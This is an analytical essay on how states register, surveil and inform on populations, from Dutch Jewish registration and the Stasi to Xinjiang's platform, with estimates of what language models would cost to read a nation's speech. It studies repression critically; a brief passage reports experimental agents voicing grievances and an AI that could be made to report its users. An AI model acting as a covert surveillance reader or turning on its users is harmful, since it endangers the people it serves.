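Villagers can tell one Jan from another without surnames, but a tax collector from the capital can't, so states made people take permanent surnames. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines sent out a catalogue of surnames for local officials to assign to families. The US Army used a cruder method in 1884 on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where it made every man wear a numbered brass tag whose shape showed his tribe. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes a 1901 memoir whose author thought that any American who tried to remember the men's names would soon be lost. He described how an officer picked out a group of deer poachers by walking down a line of men and looking only at their tags.

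Surnames helped officials identify people, and property maps helped them identify landowners, so they could tax a field without asking the neighbours whose it was. A residence register is much more useful to the police than a census, because it records each person's moves from one address to the next, while a census counts everybody at one moment. Dutch municipalities had kept such registers since 1850, and in 1938 they switched to a separate card for each person.

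Scott argued that the same records can serve a vaccination campaign or a persecution. One of his examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, with each dot representing ten Jews. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education site, city officials had already counted the Jewish residents while planning a ghetto.

### From a record to an arrest

A record leads to an arrest only if officials collect the information, classify the person, link the record to an address, keep the address current and give it to an office that makes arrests. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) reconstructs these steps from the surviving letters between Dutch mayors and the national registry inspectorate.

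The Germans first wanted to compile a list of Jews from the existing registers. Jacob Lentz, the head of the inspectorate, told them that this wouldn't work. The cards showed only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, and tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years. So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form at the town hall. About 160,000 people did. Hardly anyone refused, partly because many assumed that officials could easily get the information from the registers anyway.

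Mayors then marked each form to show whether the person counted as a full, half or quarter Jew. Lentz checked the forms closely. He sent comments back to 324 of the 526 municipalities that submitted them, most often about a missing signature, and 83 had to add or correct a classification. Local clerks wrote a "J" on the registry cards of full Jews and fixed a small clip to the top so they could find the cards at a glance. The identity cards that all citizens had to carry from the summer of 1941 also showed who was Jewish.

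Addresses went out of date quickly. Jews had needed a permit to move since October 1941, but the security police still asked municipalities for new lists in 1942, just before the deportations began. Most municipalities had to supply five copies in German. Meanwhile, 25 typists from the Jewish Council, which the Germans had set up to pass on their orders, helped copy the forms onto index cards. One set of cards went to the German office that selected people for deportation. Most victims then either received a summons at their registered address or were taken from home by police.

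The records also exposed doubtful claims. In 1941, 18,886 full Jews had stated that they were married to non-Jews, a group the Germans later exempted from deportation. Lentz's office thought the number too high and made them declare their marriages again. By the end of November 1942, only about 9,500 had done so. Some people had misunderstood the original question, but Tammes thinks fewer people might have died if nobody had counted.

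### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

The table draws mainly on Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands* and their longer comparison for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), *General Introduction Part II*. The registration details come from Tammes.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share killed | about 74% | about 38% | about 25% |
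| Registration | Uniform and kept current | Separate Jewish registers everywhere, with address changes sent to the German police | Good in Paris, careless in the provinces |
| Occupation | Nazi civilian administration with a strong SS | Military administration | Military administration in the north, French government at Vichy |
| Deported Jews whom regular local police had arrested | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |
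| Large hiding networks | From spring 1943 | From autumn 1942 | From autumn 1942 |

The quality of registration differed much less between the Netherlands, Belgium and France than the share of Jews killed did. The historian Johan Blom considered the thorough Dutch bureaucracy decisive, especially its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. But Belgium had good registers too, and Antwerp hired forty extra clerks and updated its Jewish register every day. In France, the Paris police kept a file of Jews with about 27,000 cards for the foreign Jews they meant to arrest in July 1942, and they caught nearly 13,000 people in two days.

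Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to who controlled the deportations. The German police in the Netherlands had a nearly free hand and used deception, such as granting tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later withdrawing them. In Belgium, violent public raids in the summer of 1942 frightened the remaining Jews into hiding early. In France, the Vichy government first handed over foreign Jews, then stopped the large-scale arrests after church leaders protested.

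They also attribute about a third of the gap in Jewish death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium to the police. Dutch regular police arrested about 19% of the country's Jews, against 7% in Belgium, and this difference of 12 percentage points is about a third of the gap. The estimate is too simple, because it assumes that nobody else would have caught those people.

Terrain may also have lowered Jewish survival in the Netherlands, which had few forests and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller doubt that this mattered much, since more than 200,000 Dutch men later hid from forced labour. But Croes points out in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006) that better terrain might still have helped Jews who couldn't find a hiding place.

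Croes and Tammes instead compared Dutch municipalities with one another. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents against a memorial book of the dead and found that 52% had survived in Enschede but only 19% in Winterswijk. A later study, reported by the NL Times, found that fewer than 10% had survived in five municipalities in Groningen province. Since officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, registration can't explain these differences. The local share of pro-German policemen explains some of them. Croes concludes that registration made persecution easier but did not doom the people on the lists. That is fair, but if registration raised the death rate equally in every town, a comparison of towns would not show it.

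Tammes also sorted 21 occupied or collaborating territories by whether officials registered Jews before the deportations and killings, only partly or later, or not at all. His trend line for the share of Jews killed rises from about 59% where registration came first to 81% where there was none, though with so few cases the rise could be chance. If registration were essential, the share should have been lowest where there was none. In the Baltic states, where officials had no list, local helpers often pointed out the victims. Danish officials had no list either, and about 7,200 of Denmark's 8,000 Jews escaped by boat to Sweden after a German plan to deport them leaked.

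The evidence on people who avoided registration is also weak. Seltzer and Anderson claim that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews because they stayed off the lists. Croes used individual records and found no national difference in death rates between Dutch and German Jews.

The comparison shows that mass murder could happen without a register and that the quality of a register didn't determine how many died. It can't show how many people the Dutch register helped to kill, because three countries are too few to separate so many causes. Registers probably mattered most where the persecutors were strangers, few in number and keen to avoid a public disturbance, as they were in the Netherlands. The Germans had about 4,700 policemen there, and they had learned from a general strike in February 1941 to avoid public violence.

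### Punch cards and IBM

Lentz also rented a Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, supplied such machines and processed Germany's censuses of 1933 and 1939. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM knowingly helped the Nazis identify Jews and that its machines made the speed and scale of the persecution possible. The business dealings are well documented, but the claim about speed and scale is much more doubtful.

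Punch cards made deportations easier to plan, but they were not essential for finding people. The holes in a card recorded details such as age group and religion as codes. A machine could quickly count the Jewish tailors under forty in each district, but the police needed their names and addresses. In the Netherlands, the machine mainly produced a volume of statistics, while the deportation office worked from index cards that typists had copied. Tammes reports a dispute over whether the 1939 census in Austria supplied the transport lists of early 1941. Two historians doubt that it did, because nobody had yet put the addresses on cards and many were out of date, but they think the totals helped officials plan the trains.

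### Census maps and identity cards

Officials can sometimes find people without knowing their names. Seltzer and Anderson use "mesodata" to mean counts for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau published its first special tabulation of Japanese Americans from the 1940 census. It later provided the army with maps showing how many lived on each city block and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with the removals.

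American law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no proof that it had released any. A few years later, they found that in 1943 the bureau had given the Treasury names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, under a wartime law that suspended the confidentiality requirement. But the army hadn't needed names for the mass removals on the West Coast. It knew which blocks to cover, and posted notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry to report.

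Identity cards are most useful when the person checking them doesn't know the person carrying them. In the 1930s, Rwanda's Belgian rulers used a population register to divide people into Hutu and Tutsi, categories that had been much looser before. The register and its identity cards were still in use in 1994. Local offices sent lists classified by ethnicity to the capital. Seltzer and Anderson report that organisers used this information to plan killings, though nobody had yet established exactly how. Militiamen at roadblocks used the cards to identify whom to kill, but killers in the villages could do without them because people there had known one another for years.

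A false record protects someone only while the people who check it trust it. Forged cards saved some Tutsi at the roadblocks, but militiamen who knew about the forgeries killed some people with Hutu cards because they looked Tutsi.

### Where registers broke

False papers were more useful in Belgium, where many Jews used them to live among the rest of the population, than in the Netherlands. The best chance of changing a record there was to persuade Hans Calmeyer, the German lawyer who ruled on doubtful ancestry. He accepted many claims he had reason to think were false and, by common estimates, saved about 3,000 people.

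Sabotage by officials is harder to assess. René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service under Vichy, worked for the resistance and died in Dachau in 1945. Admirers say he prevented his machines from recording who was Jewish, but Seltzer and Anderson list him among the officials whose proposals for new data collection put Jews in greater danger. Both accounts may be partly true.

Destroying or moving a register worked only if it happened early and the persecutors couldn't replace the information. In September 1943, the Jewish community in Copenhagen moved its files into public archives nine days before German soldiers searched its offices. In Athens, Italian troops destroyed the lists of Jews as they withdrew, and the chief rabbi refused to supply new ones. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. The Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry in March 1943,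 and British aircraft bombed Lentz's headquarters in April 1944. By the time of the bombing, the Germans had already deported most of the Jews they would catch in the Netherlands.

Keeping records in separate files also gave some protection. Lentz had said it would take years to connect people in the current registers with their grandparents in older ones. Unlike forgery and sabotage, this obstacle was unintentional, and the Germans got around it only because people registered themselves.

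### Xinjiang's platform

China has removed much of this obstacle in Xinjiang, where the government has singled out 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims for repression. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about people and flags those it classes as suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app through which officials use the platform and found that it prompted them to investigate, for example, anyone who used an unusual amount of electricity or drove a car registered to somebody else.

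Sania and colleagues list medical, utility and location records among the platform's sources, along with a database of second-hand cars. Officials also entered what they saw on home visits. According to a leaked police bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps.

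Most of this was ordinary database work, since a simple query can find a driver who doesn't own the car. AI contributed mainly through the cameras, some of which fed software that could supposedly pick out Uyghurs. Nobody can calculate a meaningful error rate for the platform, because the authorities have never defined "suspicious" in a way that anyone could check. The platform also depended on large numbers of officials to visit homes, enter data and make arrests.

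### Linked databases in democracies

Democratic governments have kept many files separate by law, and some are now combining them. In March 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to eliminate "information silos" and share their unclassified records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax authority could match only about 47,000, or less than 4%, and in November 2025 a federal judge blocked further sharing. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE also had a tool from the software company Palantir that mapped possible targets and scored how likely each address was to be current. The German security police also dealt with outdated addresses in 1942, by demanding new lists from Dutch municipalities.

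The US government also expanded a system for checking immigration status so that states could run whole voter rolls through it. In October 2025, Texas announced that the system had flagged 2,724 possible noncitizens among more than 18 million voters. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials said that about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship. Some federal records still listed people as foreigners after they had become citizens, so the system flagged them by mistake.

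Rule-based systems can be much less accurate. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system compared employers' records with unemployment claims and automatically accused people of fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

These errors came to light because people could appeal, sue or talk to reporters. A government that had weakened the courts and the press would have the same linked files and would not need to build a register first.

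### What AI adds to a register

Ordinary databases can already search millions of records, join files that share an identity number and apply fixed rules. AI is most useful where records are messy, are written in everyday language or do not show who belongs to the group a ruler wants to find.

Statisticians have matched records without shared ID numbers for decades, but language models can also use hints such as a job, a hobby or a former town. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested this by linking people's accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles after removing direct identifiers. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches when 90% of the matches it claimed were right, while older methods found almost none. Discussion accounts contain far more personal text than a typical tax file, so government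 records might be harder to match. Even if 90% of matches were right, a police force that made 100,000 arrests based on them would arrest the wrong person 10,000 times.

Free text can also reveal things that nobody asked about. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 Reddit users' comments and asked it to guess facts such as where the users lived and what they earned. It was right about 85% of the time. They tested it on facts that human readers had also been able to infer, so the figure overstates how well it would do on people who reveal little. Newer models are more capable, and they can read the letters and case notes that government offices have accumulated for decades.

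Guessing someone's group doesn't always require a language model. Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname belong to a minority, and that members of the minority are five times as likely as other people to live in a particular neighbourhood. If the name and the neighbourhood give independent clues, the odds that a resident with that surname belongs to the minority are

(0.4 / 0.6) × 5 = 3.3 to 1,

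or about 77%. American regulators use this kind of calculation to check whether lenders discriminate. With it, block counts like those of 1942 become a guess about each person.

Guessing who belongs to a group works badly when the group is small. In a country of 10 million people with a minority of 100,000, a system that catches 95% of the minority and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce 95,000 correct names and 495,000 wrong ones. For nine out of ten names to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of everyone else. A ruler who wants to frighten everyone may not mind the errors, but he would still need enough police and cells for nearly 600,000 people.

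AI therefore changes some of these failures more than others. It could link current residents to their grandparents in digitised records much faster than Lentz's staff could, and it could check a false statement against many other files. It would also remove the clerk who quietly leaves a column blank. But a wrong match can spread through every linked file, and a current address is little use once the person has fled, as the Germans found in Copenhagen.

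Not collecting data on traits such as religion and race is the simplest safeguard, and it may be the hardest to replace. Seltzer and Anderson call it the ultimate safeguard. After the war, the Dutch stopped recording religion in the census and the population register, and a French law of 1978 restricted computer files on people's race, religion and politics. Such measures protect people much less when a government can infer the data it hasn't collected. The occupiers of the Netherlands in 1941 could not do that, and relied on the forms that 160,000 people filled in.

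## Secret police, informers and automated surveillance

The police can learn from a register where someone lives, but not what he says to his friends or whether he would join a protest. Twentieth-century dictatorships relied on secret police to find that out, and the secret police relied on other people to tell them. These secret police forces differed enormously in size.

| | Full-time staff | Inhabitants | Inhabitants per staff member |
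|---|---|---|---|
| Gestapo (Germany, before the war) | about 7,000 | 66 million | 9,400 |
| NKVD state security (Soviet Union, 1937) | roughly 25,000 | 162 million | 6,500 |
| Stasi (East Germany, 1989) | 91,015 | 16 million | 176 |

The Soviet figure is the least certain, and it excludes border troops, camp guards and ordinary police. The Stasi figure covers all staff, including night watchmen. Historian Gary Bruce, a contributor to *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (edited by Spiekermann, 2014), found that only 24 of the 53 employees in the district of Perleberg watched people. If that proportion held nationally, the Stasi had one such officer for about every 390 inhabitants, still far more relative to population than the other two forces had.

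### Tips, quotas and informers

The Gestapo had few officers in any one place, even by the higher estimate of its size. Cologne had 69 for 750,000 people, according to The Independent's review of *The Gestapo*. Historians disagree about how large the force became. Frank McDonough put its maximum at 16,000 full-time officers, according to Foy's 2017 review of the same book. *Gestapo. The Third Reich's political police*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, gives a peak of 31,000 in 1944, which may include more of the staff in occupied countries.

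The Gestapo had too few officers to watch the whole population, and it didn't try to. It concentrated on Communists, Jews, Jehovah's Witnesses and people the regime regarded as social outsiders, and relied heavily on tips. McDonough found that 26% of Gestapo cases began with a denunciation, usually by a neighbour or relative. The Irish Times' *Careless whispers* reports estimates that only 15% of cases began with the Gestapo's own surveillance, and that about 40% of denunciations had personal motives. A Berlin stoker reported a prostitute who had given him a venereal disease, and the authorities put her in a concentration camp.

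The historian Robert Gellately sampled files on forbidden friendships between Germans and Polish workers. His figures, which the University of Oregon reproduces, show that voluntary denunciation was the largest source of cases in most of the three regions he studied, and that none came from the Gestapo's own observation. *Social Penetration and Police Action* argues that the image of an all-powerful Gestapo suited Germans after the war because it presented them as victims of the police rather than helpers. But most Germans never denounced anyone, and a man who reports his neighbour over a grudge may not care about the regime. In *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), Gellately argues that such cases should make historians reconsider what they mean by consent to a dictatorship.

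In 1937 and 1938, the NKVD, Stalin's security police, arrested people to fill quotas instead of waiting for tips. On 30 July 1937, its head, Nikolai Yezhov, signed Order 00447, which gave each region one quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to camps. The first quotas came to about 76,000 shootings and 193,000 camp sentences. Officers picked victims from card files of former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), priests and ex-prisoners, and beat the people they arrested to make them name accomplices. Three-man panels passed sentence without seeing the accused. Regional chiefs asked Moscow for higher quotas and usually got them. By November 1938, the panels had sentenced about 767,000 people under this order, about half of them to death. Across all its operations, the NKVD executed around 680,000 people in those two years.

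A quota suffers little from control loss because officials at every level understand a number and can meet it without doing the hard part of the original order, which was to find actual enemies.

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had a far larger staff but killed far fewer people. In 1989 it also had 173,000 informers, or about 189,000 including those of its foreign intelligence service and some smaller groups, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's website. Staff and informers together made up about one in fifty adults. From the 1960s the Stasi preferred quiet methods, such as wrecking people's reputations with rumours, blocking promotions and keeping young people out of university. Jens Gieseke, another contributor to *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, reports that 70% to 80% of its arrests after 1961 involved people who had tried to leave the country.

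Even the Stasi, the most thorough of the three secret police forces, needed people to come forward. It therefore differed less from the Gestapo than historians used to suggest when they said that the Gestapo waited for volunteers while the Stasi had to recruit its informers. In 1955, between 30% and 50% of the Stasi's major operations against suspected opponents began with anonymous tips. In Perleberg in the late 1980s, at least 40% of monitoring operations began with opened mail or with "contact persons", such as headteachers and factory managers, who weren't on the informer roster.

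### Why people who hate a regime don't act

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt described how Stalin's purges used guilt by association to cut people off from one another. An arrest put the victim's friends and colleagues in danger, and many denounced him at once to save themselves. It was safest to avoid close friendships. Arendt called the resulting inability to act with others "isolation", and thought that ordinary tyrants produced it too. Total domination also produced what she called "loneliness", in which people lose even the company of others in private life, which tyrants usually leave them.

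Informers can isolate people without many arrests. Perleberg had one informer for every 76 people aged 18 to 65. If informers had been spread evenly, a group of ten adults would have had a 12% chance of including at least one, and a group of fifty a 48% chance. The Stasi aimed its informers at groups it suspected, so the risk in those groups was higher. A few friends could speak fairly freely, but anyone who wanted to start an organisation had to assume that one of its members would report him.

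Fear also led people to overestimate the Stasi. Bruce notes that people who refused to inform suffered no consequences, and that someone could escape recruitment by telling a friend about the approach. East Germans didn't know this at the time. Some historians conclude from the lack of punishment that most informers volunteered freely. Bruce objects, with good reason, that a person who expects to lose his job for refusing isn't choosing freely, even if the threat is empty.

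The economist Timur Kuran explained how such beliefs can keep a government in power. In his 1991 article *Now out of Never*, he distinguished people's private preferences from those they express in public. East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled each other as well as the police, and made their governments look invincible.

Suppose that ten people all want to protest, but each will join only once a certain number of others are protesting. Those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. Now suppose that the second person becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one. He joins, the two of them bring in the third, and the process continues until nine of the ten are protesting. Only one person's threshold differs between the two cases, so even a perfect survey of opinion the day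 before would have looked almost the same in both.

Secret police can stop protest from spreading by arresting the first protester before a second person sees him, or by raising the number of protesters each person needs to see before joining. They can do both without knowing what most people think. But when people hide their discontent, the government can't see the danger either, as Ceaușescu found when the crowd jeered him.

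### What spying and propaganda changed

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, the economists Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) tried to measure the damage that Stasi informers did. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have quite different numbers of informers. The average county had about 3.8 per thousand inhabitants, with a range from 1.2 to 10.3. The economists used these differences across borders, and compared people by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they moved afterwards.

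An extra 1.4 informers per thousand people (one standard deviation) lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation and income by about 84 euros a month. It also raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily watched counties participated less in politics too. A peer-reviewed version of the study (2021) again found lasting damage to trust.

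The effect on trust is small, but this method can't detect harm that the Stasi did equally everywhere. It also can't fully separate the effect of informers from that of everything else a zealous district office did. The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had closed, so the results suggest that people stayed wary after the surveillance ended. They don't show how many protests the informers prevented.

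Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), used a similar natural experiment to study propaganda. Hills and distance from transmitters gave some German towns better radio reception than others for reasons unrelated to politics. Before 1933, when the Weimar government controlled the news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler took over the radio, the effect reversed. Broadcasts also increased denunciations of Jews, but only in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they backfired where antisemitism had historically been low. On this evidence, propaganda was much better at mobilising people who already half agreed than at changing the minds of those who didn't. Mobilising sympathisers is very useful to a police force that relies on tips.

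### What the files missed

The Stasi's files eventually filled about 111 kilometres of shelves. Informers in Perleberg alone wrote more than 5,000 reports a year in the mid-1980s. At the same rate per informer, 173,000 informers would have produced about 1.4 million reports a year. That was far too many for anyone in Berlin to read, so the leadership worked from junior officers' summaries.

Those officers earned promotion and bonuses partly by recruiting informers and meeting them often. Officers in Perleberg recorded 2,430 meetings in 1984 and 2,787 in 1987, treating more meetings as more security. Under this pressure, officers recruited whoever was easiest to get. About half of all informers belonged to the ruling party, although the leadership complained that everyone knew who the party members were and kept quiet around them. Roughly 40% of registered informers weren't really spies. Some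 only lent the Stasi a flat for meetings, and others reported on the general mood. Gieseke adds that officers exaggerated the quality of their informers' work and often recorded "political conviction" as the motive of people they had frightened into informing.

Some of the tips were invented. A man of seventy told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before they concluded that he was punishing her for refusing to sleep with him. In the village of Dabel, where a historian later counted 46 informers, somebody painted hostile slogans in the 1960s, once on the local policeman's wall. Officers were sure that the villagers knew who had done it, but for years nobody would tell them.

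The largest failure came in 1989. In June, the Stasi counted about 2,500 people in opposition groups, with a hard core of about 60. On 31 August, its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like the one on 17 June 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it wasn't. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The June count may well have been accurate. The other marchers weren't in the files as opponents because they hadn't yet behaved like it, as Kuran's account would predict.

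Gieseke leaves open whether the marchers had stopped fearing the Stasi or had guessed that the government would no longer shoot. He also thinks the Stasi's late expansion partly substituted for control the party was losing, since officers tried to monitor more and more of life while punishing less of what they found.

### The cost of listening to everyone

AI could remove the limit on reading. To see by how much, take a country of 16 million people, about the size of East Germany. Mehl and colleagues, who recorded students in the United States and Mexico for a study published in *Science* in 2007, found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone did so, the country would produce 256 billion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 in an hour, so reading it all would take

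256 billion / 15,000 = 17 million hours a day.

That much reading would take 2.1 million people, or one in eight East Germans, working eight-hour shifts with no days off. The Stasi would have needed 23 times its actual staff for this task alone.

Companies charge for the use of language models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. At that ratio, the daily total is about 341 billion tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025, it charged 5 cents per million input tokens for it and $1.25 per million for GPT-5, its best model at the time.

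| Reader | Daily cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million people at $10 an hour | $171 million | $62 billion |
| GPT-5 at its launch price | $427,000 | $156 million |
| GPT-5 nano at its launch price | $17,000 | $6 million |

The cheapest option costs about 39 cents per inhabitant per year, but these figures exclude the cost of placing a microphone near every conversation and keeping it working. They also exclude transcription, which costs more than having a model read the text. At 150 words a minute, each person speaks for about 107 minutes a day. At 0.3 cents a minute, a price OpenAI charged for transcription in 2025, transcribing everyone's speech would cost $1.9 billion a year. The figures also leave out the models' written answers, storage, recordings of noise and silence, and the officers who follow up the results. A government would probably run its own models to keep the recordings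 secret, so it would need its own hardware. It could save money by listening only to some people or searching for keywords first.

Even with these additions, the work would cost a tiny fraction of what human readers would, and a medium-sized state could afford it. Collecting the sound and acting on the results would then be harder than understanding what was said. Written messages are easier to monitor than speech because phones and companies have already collected them.

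Automated surveillance might also do less damage to friendship than the Stasi did. A person who fears informers has to distrust his friends, whereas one who fears his phone can leave it at home and still trust them. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if the police used recorded conversations to blackmail people into informing.

### Would a terror state mind false alarms?

Suppose 16,000 of the 16 million are real opponents, and a system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else.

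| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 opponents | 15,840 | 160 |
| 15,984,000 others | 159,840 | 15,824,160 |

The system flags 175,680 people, of whom only 9% are opponents, so no court that cared about guilt could rely on it. If the 1% false-positive rate applies every day and each day's errors are independent, the system would flag 97% of the innocent population at least once within a year.

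The NKVD of 1937 would probably not have objected to too many denunciations, since it was filling quotas. The Nazi leadership faced a milder version of this problem. According to Gellately's review of *The Gestapo*, Hitler complained that Germany was becoming a land of denouncers and snoopers, but the regime decided that too many tips were better than too few.

False alarms don't stop surveillance from deterring opposition either. In this example, a person who stays loyal has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one who joins the opposition has a 99% chance. That gap gives people a strong reason to stay loyal, even though most of those in the cells are innocent. The fact that only 9% of flagged people are real opponents matters to the officer deciding whom to question, but it doesn't change the risk a citizen takes by joining the opposition.

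A ruler would mind for more practical reasons. The police have to deal with all 175,680 cases, which is about two per employee for a force as large as the Stasi but about a hundred for one as thinly staffed as the prewar Gestapo. If the ruler detains everyone on the list, he loses engineers and officers he needs and gives their families a reason to hate him. And if the error rate climbs so high that loyalty no longer makes people safer, they have less to lose by rebelling. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938 and had Yezhov shot in 1940.

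A second check would help a ruler who wanted accuracy. If investigators correctly confirmed 99% of the opponents on the list and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others, 91% of the remaining names would be opponents. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A copy of the same model would mostly repeat them. An officer who interviews the neighbours would make different mistakes, which is one reason a state with excellent software would still want informers.

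### Cameras and committees in China

China is the best place to look for the effects of automated surveillance, because its government has spent heavily on it and still has an enormous party organisation. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched local governments' purchases of facial recognition with reports of unrest. They found that officials bought more of it after protests, and that protests then became less common. Officials might buy the most where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers looked at how places responded to weather that makes protests more likely. This weather led to fewer protests in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for ordinary customers.

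This is good evidence that something about these purchases reduced unrest. It is less clear that the software was the cause, because a police force that buys facial recognition may also be hiring, reorganising and installing ordinary cameras. News reports are also an imperfect measure of protests, especially in a country that censors the news.

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends mostly on people and the Communist Party's organisation, including neighbourhood committees, party cells in workplaces, and police lists of "key individuals" whom officers visit and question. He estimates from scattered local records that very roughly 1% of the population inform for the authorities. That is close to the Stasi's share, but in China it means more than ten million people. Most of this system existed before the cameras, and Pei expects other dictators who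 buy Chinese equipment to be disappointed, because they can't also buy the party's organisation.

Pei and Beraja can both be right. A camera that recognises a wanted person is little use unless an officer is near enough to stop them, and China has the officers. Pei explains how the system came to work, but doesn't show that it must keep relying on so many people. The home visits in Xinjiang, for example, began before language models could read the officials' notes.

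In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Surveillance did not prevent them from gathering. Afterwards, police used phone location data and camera footage to identify protesters, then called them or visited them at home. The government ended the restrictions within weeks, perhaps because of the protests, but the police had shown people that they could identify and find those who took part.

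Facial recognition can also identify likely protesters before they arrive. Reuters examined more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, some of whom were detained in the Moscow metro before they had done anything. The metro's system, Sfera, is one of the six that Sania and colleagues compared. In Kuran's example, early arrests are the easiest way to stop a protest, because police who remove the first two people don't have to deal with the other seven.

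### Language models as censors and clerks

Keyword filters miss jokes, allusions and new slang, which is why Chinese internet companies have long employed large numbers of human censors. Language models can catch some of what these filters miss. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that somebody in China had compiled for a model meant to flag sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from businesses. A keyword filter would have trouble catching these without also blocking a lot of harmless text. The leak shows what the builders wanted, but not whether the system worked or who used it.

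OpenAI has described similar attempts by its own users. In February 2025, it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a tool to monitor protests on social media in Western countries. In October 2025, it reported that another user had asked for help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In February 2026, it described a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who kept notes on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. According to the notes, the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

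These cases come from a company that sees only what people type into its own product and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. They probably leave out the most capable agencies, which are unlikely to use an American chatbot for secret work. But they suggest how governments adopt such tools. Police and contractors are using language models for paperwork, programming and first drafts within operations that still employ many people. I have seen no public evidence that any government has a language model reading most of its citizens' private conversations.

 

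### Persuasion one person at a time

Nazi radio broadcasts backfired in some towns, perhaps because they gave the same message to listeners who agreed and listeners who didn't. A chatbot can instead answer each person's objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A 2025 study, also led by Hackenburg, found that language models persuaded mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

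These results overturn the assumption that a skilled human will always be more convincing, but they don't show that a government could persuade a population to love it. People in experiments agree to the conversation and have no particular reason to distrust the other side. A citizen who knows that the police run the chatbot will probably say whatever is safe, hiding his preferences from it as East Germans hid theirs from each other, and the ruler would learn little about what he really thinks. The danger is greater where people trust an assistant for everyday help and don't know who decides what it tells them about politics. Users would also tell such an assistant opinions they have never told anyone else.

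### AI in citizens' hands

Citizens can use the same abilities to watch the government. *Building Political Superintelligence* compares AI with the printing press, which made information cheap, and argues that AI makes it easy to find and analyse. Few people have time to follow a city council, but an AI agent could read every meeting's minutes, warn someone about a decision that affects him, file a comment on his behalf and track his representative's votes. The essay cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that American politicians worked harder where newspapers covered them more closely. AI agents could extend such scrutiny to offices that no reporter covers.

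The essay acknowledges that the technology still needs much improvement. In one of its author's experiments, an AI model's advice on shareholder votes closely matched that of professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it. In another, agents given repetitive work were more likely to voice Marxist grievances, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to represent their views for years. When a group of agents tried to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and accomplished almost nothing.

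A more serious weakness is that the company running an agent can change its behaviour at any time, so a citizen who asks it to file a complaint against that company can't be sure what it will do. Many printers owned presses, but only a few companies run the most capable models. A government that controls those companies could have citizens' agents withhold information or report their users. Open models that people run on their own computers offer some protection, though police can punish people for having them.

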